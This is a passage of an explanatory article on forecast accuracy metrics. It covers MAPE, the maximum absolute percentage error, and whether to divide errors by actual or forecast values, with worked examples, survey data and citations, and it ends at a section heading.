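# Percentage error metrics for forecast evaluation: MAPE, maximum absolute percentage error and the choice of denominator

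## Forecast errors and the mean absolute percentage error

A percentage error metric measures forecast accuracy by expressing the error as a share of a reference amount, usually the actual value. If a bakery expected to sell 110 loaves and sold 100, its error was 10 loaves, or 10%. Forecasters in business and research use these metrics to compare forecasts of quantities that differ in size or unit, such as car sales and electricity use. The best known, and one of the most disputed, is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which averages the percentage errors regardless of their direction. Forecasting researchers have argued for decades about its denominator, its behaviour when the actual value is close to zero, and the kind of forecast that scores well on it.

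Every measure of this family starts from two numbers: the actual $A_t$, which is the value observed in period $t$, and the forecast $F_t$, the single number someone predicted for it. The forecast error is the difference between them:

$$e_t = A_t - F_t$$

A forecast that was too high therefore has a negative error. Many forecasters subtract the other way round. The textbook chapter *Error measures* uses forecast minus demand because it is more intuitive for over-forecasts to be positive, and notes that actual minus forecast is usual in statistics and machine learning. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, also gives over-forecasts a positive sign. All signed errors below are actual minus forecast. The order doesn't affect measures that discard the sign, but it matters for measures of bias such as the mean error, where a reader who assumes the wrong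 convention would mistake persistent over-forecasting for under-forecasting.

Two summaries of many errors recur throughout the literature. The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs and averages. The root mean square error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the square root, which brings the result back to the units of the data:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|e_t| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}e_t^2}$$

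The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) differ in how much a single large miss counts. In an example from *Error measures*, demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months and the forecast is always 11. Every miss is one unit, so both measures equal 1. If demand in one of the 10-unit months is 20 instead, the MAE rises to 1.8 and the RMSE to 3.

### Why raw errors do not pool

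Both measures work well for comparing two methods on the same series, but they are much less useful for comparing series. An MAE of 15 is excellent if average demand is 2,000 and poor if average demand is 30. When errors are averaged over many series, the series with large values dominate the average. Squaring strengthens this effect, because an error a thousand times larger than another has a square a million times larger.

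The M-competition of 1982 tested more than twenty forecasting methods on 1,001 time series. The econometrician Arnold Zellner later claimed that a Bayesian method had been the most accurate, since it had the lowest RMSE. In 1988 the statistician Chris Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little effect (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992, *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*). *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) also found that good performance on the mean square error in the competition came from a small number of series, through the effects of scale.

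### Definition and a worked example

Percentage errors remove the scale before any averaging takes place. The absolute percentage error (APE) of one forecast is the absolute error divided by the absolute actual, times 100, and the MAPE is the arithmetic mean of the APEs:

$$\text{APE}_t = 100\times\frac{|A_t-F_t|}{|A_t|} \qquad\qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\text{APE}_t$$

Weisstein's mathematical encyclopedia entry *Mean Absolute Percentage Error* restricts the formula to nonzero observed values, since an observed value of zero would mean dividing by zero. In software engineering, the same quantity is called the mean magnitude of relative error and is usually expressed as a fraction.

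Take three periods with actuals of 100, 50 and 10 and forecasts of 110, 40 and 20.

| Period | Actual | Forecast | Error (A − F) | Absolute error | APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | −10 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | +10 | 10 | 20% |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 10 | 100% |

Every forecast missed by 10 units, so the MAE and the RMSE are both 10. The MAPE is (10 + 20 + 100) / 3 = 43.3%. No period had an error near 43%, and without the third period the MAPE would be 15%.

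The reason shows up if one rearranges the formula, as *Error measures* does. For positive actuals,

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{A_t}\,|A_t-F_t|$$

which is the MAE with each absolute error multiplied by a weight of $1/A_t$ (and by 100, to make a percentage). In the example the weights are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10. A unit of error in the third period counts ten times as much as a unit of error in the first, and that period supplies 77% of the MAPE although it accounts for only 6% of the total volume. Dividing by the actual thus cures the dominance of large values by giving small ones the upper hand. It also has a side effect on behaviour, since under this weighting a forecaster can often improve the score by forecasting low.

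One defence is to report the median APE, the middle value when the APEs are sorted by size. If the third forecast in the example rises from 20 to 60, that period's APE jumps to 500% and the MAPE to 176.7%, but the median stays at 20%. This stability is useful if the 60 was a typing error, but it hides a large error if the 60 was a real forecast that led to excess stock. Armstrong and Collopy recommend the median APE for choosing the most accurate method when many series are available, but found medians of little value for tuning a model because small improvements often leave the median unchanged.

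The mean and median can also differ widely in real data. *Forecast accuracy of demand for registered nurses and its determinants*, a study of workforce forecasts in South Korea, gathered 105 forecast horizons with MAPEs between 0.2% and 191.3%. Their mean was 34.8% and their median 20.3%, so the mean alone overstates the error at a typical horizon.

### The need for a true zero

Dividing the error by the actual value makes sense only on a ratio scale, where zero means none of the quantity being measured. Sales, populations and weights are measured on ratio scales. Converting them to another unit, such as from kilograms to pounds, multiplies the error and the actual value by the same factor, so the percentage error does not change. Celsius is not a ratio scale, because its zero is set at the freezing point of water.

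Suppose the temperatures on two days are 20 °C and 2 °C. Forecaster X predicts 24 °C and 2 °C, and forecaster Y predicts 20 °C and 3 °C. In Celsius, X's APEs are 20% and 0%, for a MAPE of 10%, and Y's are 0% and 50%, for a MAPE of 25%, so X ranks first. In Fahrenheit, the actual temperatures are 68 and 35.6 degrees, X's error on the first day is 7.2 degrees, and Y's error on the second is 1.8 degrees. X's MAPE is then 5.3% and Y's is 2.5%, so Y ranks first, although the forecasts are the same. Y has the lower MAE on either scale.

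The actuals should also be positive. Weisstein warns against using the measure for data whose values may differ in sign, such as profits or growth rates. But Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, report that they regularly find machine-learning papers that compute a MAPE on series with values between −1 and 1, because the researchers mistake it for a generic error measure for time series.

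Use of the APE differs by field, roughly as one would expect. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, counted the error measures used by forecasting papers in the 2008 volumes of leading journals. In the two forecasting journals, 13 of 57 such papers used the APE, compared with 2 of 109 in the four meteorology journals. Temperature's arbitrary zero cannot be the whole explanation, because rainfall and wind speed have a meaningful zero. Meteorologists' long-standing preference for squared error probably plays a part.

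### How widely forecasters use it

The measure is far more common in business. Gneiting collects four surveys of organisations, in which 9% of respondents used the APE in 1982, 52% in 1995, 45% in 2006 and 44% in 2007. He supposes that it suits business because firms mostly forecast demand, sales and costs, which don't go below zero.

The rise after 1982 is smaller than it looks, because respondents to the first survey were asked a different question. In *Evaluation of Extrapolative Forecasting Methods*, Carbone and Armstrong (1982) asked people at a conference in Quebec City to write down the criteria that *should* be used to evaluate forecasting methods, without giving them a list to choose from. Seven of the 75 practitioners named the MAPE, which gives the 9% figure. So did 15 of the 70 academics, and pooling both groups gives the 15% that Botchkarev (2018) reports for the same survey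 in *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*. The 2007 figure comes from *Against your better judgment?*, in which Fildes and Goodwin (2007) asked 120 forecasters, most of them at practitioner conferences in the United States, which of four named measures they used. People tick a familiar name on a list more readily than they recall it unprompted. Botchkarev advises treating the series as a qualitative trend, which seems right. The three later surveys agree closely enough to conclude that around half of business forecasters used the MAPE at the time, at least among those who answer surveys.

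In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 44.2% of respondents used the MAPE, 31.7% used the MAE and 9.2% used the RMSE. A quarter named no error measure.

More recent data on the use of the MAPE are sparser. SAS's *More on forecasting benchmarks* (2012) cites a poll by the consultancy Demand Planning in which 67% of respondents used the MAPE or a volume-weighted version of it, which divides total absolute error by total actual demand. An undated Demand Planning newsletter gives a figure of 52% for the volume-weighted version alone, so many of the 67% may not be using the MAPE itself. Goodwin, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Business forecasting methods*, surveyed 370 managers in 2020 and 2021. More than 90% of the organisations that used systematic forecasting methods said they monitored accuracy, but the published results do not break this down by measure. Tichy (2023), in *Time to Retire the MAPE*,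 wants forecasters to stop using the measure but still describes it as popular.

### The case for the measure

Tichy attributes the MAPE's survival largely to its being easy to understand for the managers who act on forecasts. Those who build forecasting systems report the same. *Application of Facebook's Prophet Algorithm for Successful Sales Forecasting* (2020), which tested a forecasting tool on retail data, chose the measure partly for its simplicity and concluded from dealings with clients that stating the error clearly in relative terms was crucial to their accepting the system. This argument is stronger than it may sound to a statistician, because people outside the forecasting team can do little to hold forecasters to account with a measure they cannot interpret.

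The absence of units also makes rankings of forecasting methods more consistent across samples. Armstrong and Collopy ranked 11 methods (13 for quarterly data) on five separate subsamples of M-competition series and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between subsamples was 0.20 with the RMSE and 0.50 with the MAPE, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They estimated that, for one-year-ahead forecasts, a researcher would need 170 series with the RMSE to get the statistical significance that 49 series give with the MAPE. Some measures that compare each forecast with a simple benchmark did even better than the MAPE.

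The remaining argument depends on what a forecast error costs. The MAPE gives a 5% error the same weight whatever the size of the actual value, which is sometimes appropriate. A county that plans school places for 5% too many children wastes about 5% of its budget for places whether it has 2,000 pupils or 200,000, so a ministry that cares equally about each county's finances has good reason to average the percentages. For a warehouse, equal weighting is usually wrong. Armstrong and Collopy point out that losses in inventory control depend on the money tied up in surplus stock or lost in missed sales, and that percentages have no obvious bearing on either. If each surplus or missing unit in the three-period example costs one dollar, the error in each period costs ten dollars, and the MAE of 10 matches that loss exactly. The APE of 100% in the third period would lead the manager to prioritize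 an error no more expensive than the other two.

### Is a MAPE under 10% good?

A popular rule of thumb is to grade forecasts by fixed MAPE thresholds, and such thresholds are in current use. *Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting* (2025) describes a large manufacturer's system that reports the share of materials with a MAPE under 10%, from 10 to 20%, from 20 to 40% and over 40%. These bands are fine for showing how errors spread across a product range, but they are unreliable as grades because the achievable MAPE varies enormously with what is being forecast.

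Stephan Kolassa, a forecaster for retail chains, examined the published evidence in the practitioner journal Foresight (2008). Part of it came from the M2-competition, in which experts forecast sales for real companies. One year ahead, the method that performed best overall for each company had a MAPE of 3.8% on a paper manufacturer's sales and 23% on a pharmaceutical firm's. For the pharmaceutical firm, the same method had a MAPE of 7.2% one quarter ahead, so a forecaster could meet a fixed MAPE target at one quarter and miss it at one year without doing worse work.

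The level of detail also affects MAPE. In a 2006 survey by the Institute of Business Forecasting, which Kolassa tabulates, the average MAPE for forecasts one month ahead was 26% for individual products, 18% for product categories and 13% for aggregate sales. In grocery retail alone, he had seen "normal" errors between 20% and 60% for sales one week ahead. He concluded that published surveys cannot serve as benchmarks because they mix products, horizons, levels of detail and ways of calculating the error.

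Random variation in sales can make a 10% error target impossible to meet. Suppose that customers arrive independently at a steady average rate, so that weekly sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. A forecaster who predicts the true average $\mu$ every week will still miss by about $\sqrt{2\mu/\pi}$ units on average, which is roughly $80/\sqrt{\mu}$ percent of $\mu$. This error is 8% when sales average 100 a week and 16% when they average 25, and it exceeds 10% when they average less than about 64. The MAPE differs slightly because it divides by each week's sales instead of the average. Real demand is usually more erratic than this model assumes. In their interviews, Goodwin and colleagues heard of a company that expected errors below 20% on a product whose sales history was largely random.

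The rule can also be too lenient. A forecaster with a one-year-ahead MAPE of 9% on the paper manufacturer's sales would have been rated "good", even though the 17 methods in the competition averaged 5.2%. A more sensible benchmark is the MAPE of a trivial method on the same data. SAS suggests the random walk, which predicts that the next value will equal the last. If the random walk has a MAPE of 50%, the organisation's own process should do no worse, and if it does, something is badly wrong. Morlidge, in *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?*, similarly asks how much of an item's error was avoidable. Even then, the comparison has to cover the horizon that matters for the decision. *Improving Forecast Quality in Practice* lists averaging across horizons among the common mistakes, because it makes the firm's forecasts look better than they are.

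### Accuracy as 100 minus MAPE

Many organisations report "forecast accuracy" as 100% minus the MAPE, which gives 56.7% for the three-period example. This figure adds no information to the MAPE, and readers may take it to mean that the forecasts were right 57% of the time. That would be a hit rate, which is a different measure. If a hit means a forecast within 10% of the actual, the example has one hit in three.

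Large errors can also make the accuracy negative, because an over-forecast has no upper limit and its APE can exceed 100%. If the third forecast is 60 instead of 20, the MAPE is 176.7% and the accuracy is −76.7%, which is hard to explain. Counting negative accuracies as zero in each period gives 90%, 80% and 0%. The average is then 56.7%, the same as with a forecast of 20, even though 60 is six times the actual and 20 is only twice the actual.

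People also confuse error with accuracy, since one rises as the other falls. Weller and Crone (2012), in *Supply Chain Forecasting*, asked 200 manufacturers for their MAPE at several horizons and levels of detail, and accepted answers from 0 to 100%. The averages fell between 33% and 45%. Some answers were above 80%, and some firms reported larger errors for the near future than for the distant one, so the researchers suspected that some respondents had entered their accuracy instead. An answer of 85 could mean an error of 85% or 15%, and the average of about 40% for individual products one month ahead probably includes both errors and accuracies.

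## Maximum absolute percentage error

The maximum absolute percentage error (maximum APE) is the largest single APE in the set of forecasts under evaluation:

$$\text{Maximum APE} = \max_{t=1,\dots,n}\left(100\times\frac{|A_t-F_t|}{|A_t|}\right)$$

The maximum absolute percentage error shows the size of the worst miss, which can be hard to see from the MAPE. Eleven months with errors of 5% and one with an error of 65% give a MAPE of only 10%, so a firm that cannot survive a 65% miss needs to check the maximum as well.

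In the three-period example (actuals of 100, 50 and 10, forecasts of 110, 40 and 20), the maximum APE is 100%. Dividing by the forecasts instead gives errors of 9.1%, 25% and 50%, so the maximum is 50%. The third period, which has the smallest actual, sets the maximum in both cases. With actuals in the denominator, the first forecast could be anything from 0 to 200 without changing the maximum. Small actuals, which already have a strong influence on the MAPE, therefore influence the maximum APE even more, and an actual close to zero can make the maximum almost arbitrarily large.

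### Growth with the number of forecasts

Suppose each forecast has a 1% chance of missing by more than 50%, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ forecasts stay within 50% is $0.99^n$, so the maximum exceeds 50% with probability $1-0.99^n$. This probability is 9.6% for 10 forecasts, 63% for 100 and more than 99.99% for 1,000, even though the forecaster is equally skilled in all three cases.

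The expected size of the maximum grows as well. Rayer, Smith and Tayman (2009), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals for County Population Forecasts*, extrapolated past trends to forecast the populations of 2,482 US counties, and found that the standard deviation of the APEs was close to their mean at every horizon. The exponential distribution, in which larger errors become steadily rarer, has the same property. If APEs follow it with a mean of $\mu$, the expected maximum of $n$ independent errors is

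$$\mu\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

If absolute percentage errors are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 10%, the expected maximum is 29% for 10 forecasts, 52% for 100 and 75% for 1,000. A difference between one team's maximum over 12 forecasts and another's over 1,000 therefore mostly reflects sample size. The maximum grows more slowly when errors are correlated, as when the same recession hits several products, but adding forecasts to a set can never lower it.

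Future errors can also exceed the past maximum, although people often read it as a bound. Yohou's *MaxAbsoluteError*, which documents a forecasting library's version of the measure in raw units, describes it as "a bound on how far off the forecast can be", but it bounds only the errors already observed. If future errors come independently from the same continuous distribution as past ones, the largest of $n$ past and $k$ future errors is equally likely to be any of the $n+k$, so the chance that some future error exceeds every past one is $k/(n+k)$. After 36 monthly forecasts, that chance is 25% over the next 12 forecasts and 50% over the next 36. It is higher if conditions change for the worse.

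Nuclear safety analysts use a sample maximum as an upper bound on the 95th percentile of possible results, rather than on the largest possible result. They run a computer model of a reactor many times with randomly varied inputs and apply a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks. The probability that all $n$ runs fall below the 95th percentile is $0.95^n$, which first drops under 5% at $n=59$. The largest of 59 results is therefore above the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. OpenTURNS's *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks' method*, part of the documentation of a statistical software package, states that with 93 runs the second-largest result can be used as the same bound.

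Even with that guarantee, up to 5% of results can lie above the bound. The bound also tends to overshoot the 95th percentile substantially, as Hallee and Metzroth (2017) warn in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*. A forecaster is in a worse position than the safety analyst, who can make 59 independent runs under fixed conditions.

### The constant forecast with the smallest worst error

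If a forecaster knows only that the outcome will lie between $m$ and $M$, both positive, which single number keeps the worst percentage error as small as possible? Take division by the actual first. For outcomes below the forecast $F$, the error is $F/A-1$, which is largest at $A=m$. For outcomes above it, the error is $1-F/A$, which is largest at $A=M$. Raising $F$ increases the first of these worst cases and reduces the second, so the best forecast makes them equal:

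$$\frac{F}{m}-1 = 1-\frac{F}{M} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F=\frac{2mM}{m+M}$$

This is the harmonic mean of the two limits. When the forecast is in the denominator, the worst cases are $1-m/F$ and $M/F-1$, and setting them equal gives the midpoint:

$$F=\frac{m+M}{2}$$

Substituting either forecast into its own error formula gives the same worst error,

$$\frac{M-m}{M+m}$$

The two results agree because this error depends only on the ratio $M/m$. Dividing by the actual value is equivalent to working with $1/A$ instead of $A$, and the limits of $1/A$ have the same ratio as the limits of $A$.

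*Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)* (Kolassa and Martin, 2011) uses rolls of a six-sided die to imitate demand, so $m=1$ and $M=6$. When errors are divided by actuals, the constant forecast with the lowest maximum APE is 12/7, or about 1.71. A roll of 1 then gives an error of 0.71/1 and a roll of 6 an error of 4.29/6, both 71.4%. When errors are divided by forecasts, the best constant forecast is 3.5, and rolls of 1 and 6 both give 2.5/3.5, which is also 71.4%. If the forecast of 3.5 is instead evaluated with actuals in the denominator, its maximum APE is 250%, because a roll of 1 gives 2.5/1.

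The harmonic mean is always below $2m$, however large $M$ is. A shop that might sell anything from 10 to 1,000 units would minimise its maximum APE by forecasting 19.8, with a worst error of 98%. The calculation does not use the probabilities of different sales levels, so the forecast would still be 19.8 if the shop sold more than 900 units in almost every week. This makes the method useful when the probabilities cannot be estimated, but otherwise it discards valuable information.

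If all actuals are positive, forecasting zero every time gives a maximum APE of exactly 100%. A forecaster whose maximum APE is higher would therefore have scored better on this measure by always forecasting zero, which is a good reason not to base a forecaster's pay on it.

### Where the measure appears

IBM's statistics package SPSS reports the measure as MaxAPE for its time-series models. IBM defines it as "The largest forecasted error, expressed as a percentage" and recommends it for imagining a worst-case scenario. SPSS also reports MaxAE, the largest error in the units of the data, which may come from a different period than MaxAPE. If the first forecast in the three-period example were 112 instead of 110, MaxAE would be 12, from the first period, while MaxAPE would still be 100%, from the third.

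SPSS presents both as measures of fit, so they describe how well a model follows the series used to build it. Errors on new data are usually larger, and the maximum in the output is therefore likely to understate the worst forecast error. A planner who needs forecasts a year ahead should compute the maximum from year-ahead forecasts of data not used to build the model.

A single large error is weak evidence of a bad model. IBM's *Examining the model*, a tutorial on forecasting subscriber numbers in several markets, considers the mean and maximum absolute percentage errors together. The MAPEs are around 1% and most of the maxima lie between 1.8% and 3.7%, but the fourth market has a maximum of nearly 7%. However, the tutorial finds no leftover patterns in that market's errors, while it does find them in the errors of the other markets, a sign that their models could be improved.

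Forecasting competitions rarely rank entries by the maximum. In 2001 the European research network EUNITE asked competitors to predict a power system's peak load on each of 31 days. *Load Forecasting Using Support Vector Machines* (Chen, Chang and Lin, 2004), which describes the winning entry, reports that the organisers originally had two measures, the MAPE and the largest error in units of load, but did not really use the second. Under that measure, a single unusual day could have decided the ranking.

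Worst-case percentage errors are much more common in engineering than in forecasting. A resistor labelled 100 ohms with a 5% tolerance should measure between 95 and 105 ohms. The labelled value corresponds to the forecast and is also the denominator, so the tolerance limits the forecast-based percentage error. A manufacturer can meet this limit by measuring the resistors and discarding those outside the range, but a sales forecaster can't discard the sales figures that fall too far from the forecast.

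In function approximation, it can be possible to prove a maximum percentage error for every input in a range, including untested ones. For example, engineers often replace $\sin x$ with $x$ for small angles, and the result is at most 0.17% too large for every angle up to 0.1 radians (about 5.7 degrees). Designers of such approximations often choose the formula with the smallest maximum relative error. The simplest example is the harmonic mean derived above, which is the best constant approximation to $f(x)=x$ between $m$ and $M$ by this criterion.

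### Other measures with similar names

According to a SAS summary of their article, Kolassa and Martin use "maxAPE" differently, to mean the absolute error divided by the larger of the actual and the forecast. SAS's *The Argument for Max(Forecast,Actual)* (2010) defends this denominator because it keeps the score between 0 and 100%. The "max" refers to the denominator in each period, and an analyst can still average the results over all periods.

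SAS's own forecasting software adds a further trap. SAS's *Statistics of Fit* defines "maximum percent error" as the largest value of $100(A_t-F_t)/A_t$, with the sign kept and zero actuals left out. The three-period example shows how far apart these quantities are:

| Period | Actual | Forecast | Signed percentage error | APE | Error divided by the larger of A and F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | −10% | 10% | 9.1% |
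| 2 | 50 | 40 | +20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | −100% | 100% | 50% |

The maximum APE is 100%. SAS's maximum percent error is only 20%, because the over-forecast in the third period gives a negative error, which SAS reports as the *minimum* percent error. Kolassa and Martin's measure averages 26.4%. If no actual was zero, the maximum APE is the larger of the absolute values of SAS's maximum and minimum percent errors. SAS's *Descriptions of Model Selection Criteria*, updated in March 2026, also lists MAXAPES, which divides the absolute error by the standard deviation. Anyone who quotes a "maxAPE" should state the formula.

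### A high quantile instead of the maximum

The usual alternative to the maximum is a high quantile of the APEs, such as the 90th percentile, which 90% of them fall below. A larger sample makes the estimate of this quantile more precise without systematically raising it. The quantile also depends much less on any one case.

In *Intercensal and Postcensal Estimation of Population Size for Small Geographic Areas*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated the populations of 3,143 US counties by interpolating between the 2000 and 2010 censuses, and treated the Census Bureau's annual estimates as the actuals. These are estimates of past populations rather than forecasts, but the percentage errors are calculated the same way. Between 2005 and 2006, the 90th percentile of the APEs rose from 3.5% to 3.6%, while the maximum rose from 27.7% to 192.4% because of St. Bernard Parish, Louisiana, which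 Hurricane Katrina had devastated in August 2005.

The maximum can also stay flat while accuracy generally declines. Wang and colleagues projected the populations of about 19,450 towns and villages from the 2010 census. The 90th percentile error rose from 2.5% in 2011 to 8.8% in 2017 as the census data aged, but the maximum stayed between 318% and 325%. In 2011 the maximum came from one Louisiana village with 1,461 residents in the census count and 340 in the Census Bureau's corrected base. This error in the starting data was so large that the maximum did not reflect the growing errors elsewhere.

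High quantiles also have some predictive value. Rayer and colleagues took the 90th percentile of the APEs from one set of ten-year forecasts and checked what percentage of errors in the next set, a decade later, fell below it. A perfect result would be 90%. The average over seven target years was 90.8%, with individual years ranging from 80.1% to 98.5%. They also report averages of about 91% for 20- and 30-year forecasts, but their tables imply that they took the percentile from the preceding census year, which a forecaster could not have known when making the forecasts. The ten-year result is therefore the fairer test, although its average was only 84.1% among counties whose populations had been shrinking by more than 10% a decade.

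With few forecasts the quantile loses its advantage, since the 95th percentile of 12 errors is nearly their maximum. It also doesn't show how large the errors above it are. A health department in St. Bernard Parish that used the 2006 estimate to calculate disease rates would have divided by nearly three times the true population, and the 90th percentile for all counties would not have revealed an error that large.

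For that reason it makes sense to print the maximum next to the MAPE, along with the number of forecasts and the period or place where the maximum occurred. Readers can then work out the average of all the other errors:

$$\frac{n\times\text{MAPE}-\text{Maximum APE}}{n-1}$$

In the three-period example, this gives 15%, the value left when the third period is excluded. In the county data, St. Bernard Parish has an APE of 192.4%, but it is one of 3,143 counties, so its error adds only 0.06 percentage points to the mean and would go unnoticed without the maximum.

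## Dividing by the actual or by the predicted value

The MAPE and the maximum APE both express an error as a share of the actual value. Some forecasters divide by the forecast instead, which gives the forecast-based percentage error:

$$100\times\frac{|A_t-F_t|}{|F_t|}$$

For positive values, both versions depend only on the ratio of the forecast to the actual, $r=F/A$. Dividing the top and bottom of each fraction by $A$ gives

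$$\frac{|A-F|}{A}=|r-1| \qquad\qquad \frac{|A-F|}{F}=\frac{|r-1|}{r}=\left|1-\frac{1}{r}\right|$$

The forecast-based error is therefore the APE divided by $r$. It is smaller than the APE when the forecast was too high and larger when the forecast was too low.

| Ratio r | Forecast if the actual is 100 | Error divided by the actual | Error divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% | 900% |
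| 0.5 | 50 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10% | 11.1% |
| 1.1 | 110 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 200 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 900% | 90% |

Swapping the forecast and the actual value replaces $r$ with $1/r$ and exchanges the two measures, so the rows for 0.1 and 10 contain the same two percentages in reverse order.

The choice hardly matters for small errors. The two versions differ by $(r-1)^2/r$, roughly the square of the error, which is about a quarter of a percentage point for an error of 5% and about one point for an error of 10%. Demand Planning Net's *Demand Metrics*, a guide for supply chain planners, calls the denominator "a moot point" in businesses with low errors. But when the APE is 50%, the forecast-based error is 33.3% if the forecast was too high and 100% if it was too low.

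Each version also limits errors in one direction. When the actual value is the denominator, the APE of an under-forecast cannot exceed 100%, because the lowest possible forecast of a positive quantity is zero, while the APE of an over-forecast has no limit. When the forecast is the denominator, the APE of an over-forecast is always below 100%, and the APE of an under-forecast has no limit.

The ceiling can produce odd judgements. Jørgensen (2007), in *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy of Software*, considers a project estimated at 1,000 hours. The APE is 67% if the project takes 3,000 hours and 69% if it takes 590, so the estimate counts as more accurate when the project takes three times as long as planned. Jørgensen believes most people would disagree. Dividing by the estimate gives 200% and 41%, which looks far more sensible, but this version has the same problem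 in the other direction. If the project takes only 10 hours, the error is 99%, slightly lower than the 100% for a project that takes 2,000 hours.

### How the denominator can change the winner

Suppose one model always forecasts half the actual value and another always forecasts 1.6 times the actual value.

| Model | Error divided by the actual | Error divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Always half the actual | 50% | 100% |
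| Always 1.6 times the actual | 60% | 37.5% |

The low model has the smaller percentage error when the analyst divides by actuals, and the high model does when the analyst divides by forecasts. More data would not change this, since each model's percentage error is the same every time. The ranking depends on the denominator because the low model is closer in units, while the high model is closer as a multiple. If the actual is 100, the low model forecasts 50 and the high model forecasts 160. The low model then misses by 50 units and the high model by 60, but the low model is off by a factor of 2 and the high model by a factor of only 1.6.

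The forecast-based error is still not a good measure of multiples. If the high model forecast 50 times the actual, its forecast-based error would be 98%, which is lower than the 100% error of the model that forecasts half the actual.

A simulation by Gneiting produced a more extreme reversal. On each of 100,000 days, three forecasters predicted the value of a volatile asset that averages 1 in the long run. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and forecast the true expected value for each day. The other two ignored the data, with the "optimist" always forecasting 5 and the "pessimist" always forecasting 0.05. With actuals in the denominator, the pessimist won with a mean error about one eighteenth of the statistician's. With forecasts in the denominator, the optimist won with a mean error of 87%, against 97% for the statistician and 1,924% for the pessimist.

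In the three-period example (actuals of 100, 50 and 10, forecasts of 110, 40 and 20), dividing by the forecasts instead of the actuals reduces the mean error from 43.3% to 28.0%. Almost all of the reduction comes from the third period, where the error drops from 100% to 50%. If the third forecast had been 60 instead of 20, the mean error would be 176.7% when dividing by the actuals but only 39.1% when dividing by the forecasts. A manager who saw only the 39.1% would have little reason to suspect that one forecast was six times the actual value.

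### The case for dividing by the actual

Green and Tashman (2009), in *Percentage Error*, asked subscribers to the journal Foresight and members of a forecasting discussion list what the denominator should be. According to a summary by SAS, 56% chose the actual value, 15% the forecast and 29% something else, such as the average of the two or the average of all actuals in the series. SAS describes the survey as non-scientific. It is also poor evidence of what firms do, because the respondents were unusually interested in forecasting and were asked which denominator they thought was right.

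The best argument for dividing by the actual is that it is the same for every competing model, so in any one period the model with the smaller absolute error always has the smaller percentage error. This isn't always true when each model's error is divided by its own forecast. If the actual is 100, a forecast of 60 misses by 40 units and a forecast of 150 misses by 50, yet their forecast-based errors are 66.7% and 33.3%. This is a serious defect when choosing between models, because a model can score better by forecasting high as well as by being close.

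Katti (2008), in *Some Observations on the Measurement of Forecast Error and Accuracy*, argues for dividing by the actual because "we want to know how the forecast deviates from the actual". That mostly restates the preference, since someone who has already spent a budget may well want to know how the actual deviates from the forecast. Katti's stronger argument is that dividing by the forecast dampens over-forecast errors. One of Katti's hypothetical products has an APE of 5,400%, so the forecast was 55 times the actual. Dividing by the forecast would give an error of 98.2%.

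The dampening has one use, which is to let a firm that insists on reporting accuracy tell large over-forecasts apart. Katti sets accuracy to zero whenever the APE exceeds 100%, so this product gets the same accuracy as another with an APE of 163%. With forecast-based errors, this product would have an accuracy of 1.8%, while the other would have an error of 62% and an accuracy of 38%. But the firm could no longer tell apart forecasts below half the actual, because their forecast-based errors all exceed 100% and their accuracy would be set to zero.

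### Can a forecaster game the denominator?

Demand Planning Net recommends dividing by the actual value, mainly because actual demand is "under no one's control", whereas forecasters choose their forecasts. When the forecast is the denominator, they can improve their scores by forecasting high when in doubt, which the guide calls "denominator management". The guide suggests that readers check for this among clients who divide by the forecast, but gives no data of its own.

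A high forecast can reduce the average error because demand is uncertain when the forecast is made. Once demand has turned out lower than the forecast, a still higher forecast would have made the error worse, since $1-A/F$ rises with $F$. But suppose demand is still unknown and equally likely to be 50 or 150. A forecast of 100, the true average, has a forecast-based error of 50% either way. A forecast of 150 has an error of 66.7% if demand is 50 and zero if demand is 150, for an average of 33.3%.

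But dividing by the actual still leaves an incentive to game the score, because the forecast is also in the numerator. The incentive is now to forecast low rather than high. In the same example, the average APE is 66.7% for a forecast of 100 and 33.3% for a forecast of 50. Forecasting low halves the APE, while forecasting high reduces the forecast-based error by only a third. Demand Planning Net concedes that dividing by actuals may encourage some under-forecasting but considers this less severe. The example does not support that view, and in practice which bias is worse depends on whether surplus stock or lost sales cost the firm more.

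People can sometimes influence the actual value, too. According to Jørgensen, a software firm that has based a project's price on an estimate of 1,000 hours and then finds this far too low may spend less effort on making the software robust and easy to maintain. This brings the actual closer to the estimate, so the measured accuracy improves although the estimate was bad. The actual can also rise towards an estimate that is too high. Jørgensen knew of a company that rewarded project leaders for accurate estimates. The leaders estimated high and used the spare hours to improve the product, which lowered productivity.

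This problem affects both versions, since both use the actual value. But it weakens the claim that dividing by actuals gives an independent standard, at least where the people whose forecasts are being evaluated also do the work being forecast. The claim still holds for rainfall or national electricity use.

### The case for dividing by the forecast

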